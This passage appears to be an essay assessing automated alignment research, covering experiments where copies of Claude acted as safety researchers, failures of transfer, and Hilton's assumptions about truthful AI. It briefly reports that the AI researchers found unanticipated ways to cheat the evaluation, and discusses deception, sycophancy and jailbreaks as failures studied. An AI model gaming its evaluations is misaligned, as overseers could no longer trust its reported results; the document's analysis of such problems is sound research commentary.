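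Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem. According to The Decoder, each had its own workspace, a vague starting direction, a forum shared with the others and access to a server that evaluated its results. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

According to The Decoder, the gain then vanished in production. A method that almost closed the gap for two small models failed to carry over, which is a small example of what the critics predict. It also illustrates Yudkowsky's warning about trying too many times. If researchers test 100 useless methods and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will look good. In its technical report, Anthropic says the AI researchers also found ways to cheat that nobody had anticipated.

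The next experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), tested more carefully whether the methods carried over. AI systems acting as researchers developed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). They tried to do well on several safety tests at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. The best methods also worked on a test the AI researchers hadn't used, in longer conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had trained.

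This is better evidence than a high score on a single test. But 4.7 times is less than half the lower figure Cotra had in mind, and a larger model isn't necessarily more capable by the same factor. People can also already measure all ten failures, which is what "well-characterized" means in the title. The experiment therefore shows that AI can help fix known problems, but leaves open whether the fixes would work on problems people can't recognise.

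The AI's best methods also beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests. Starting the AI off with human ideas didn't help. The comparison favours the AI, because the people had to submit one-shot methods and competed against the best the AI had found. Even so, if AI can do this work cheaply, people will be needed less for inventing fixes and more for designing tests. Anthropic had already concluded from the earlier experiment that designing evaluations was now the main bottleneck.

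That makes the quality of the tests critical. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI could produce alignment research that looks convincing but contains serious errors, even if no model is trying to sabotage it. Much of the research consists of fuzzy tasks that people find hard to judge, so human and AI reviewers may miss the same errors. An undetected error would be worse than finding no solution, because researchers would go on to the next model believing that model was safe.

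### Hilton's five assumptions

Hilton had named five assumptions under which truthful models would be an especially good investment. Nearly five years later, they have held up unevenly:

| Assumption in January 2022 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI is about 10 to 40 years away | In doubt at the near end, which is now just over five years off |
| It will resemble modern deep learning | Holding up, since the leading systems are still large neural networks |
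| Progress will be gradual | Broadly true so far, but AI that speeds up AI research could change this |
| Alignment doesn't need vastly more theory | Unsettled, because simple methods have mainly worked on failures people can measure |
| The current picture of the risks is incomplete | Supported by the evidence on persuasion, though nobody knows how much of the total risk lies there |

Hilton later explained that the last assumption was about risks other than power-seeking AI, such as persuasion, social upheaval, deliberate misuse, authoritarianism or unforeseen dangers. Truthful models would help with several of these even if they did little against a power-seeking system. One reader thought that power-seeking AI would probably cause a catastrophe, but also saw a more than 20% chance that persuasive AI would first destroy people's ability to prevent it. On that view, work on truthfulness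 could matter even though power-seeking was the main danger.

The assumptions about timing and gradual progress could fail together. Anthropic introduced its August results by writing that AI was beginning to build itself. If this accelerates AI research, transformative AI could arrive before 2032 and with less warning between generations. The case for practising on current models would then be strongest if a leading developer used its lead for careful oversight. That would take months, by the reader's account, but when OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, it resumed within two weeks.
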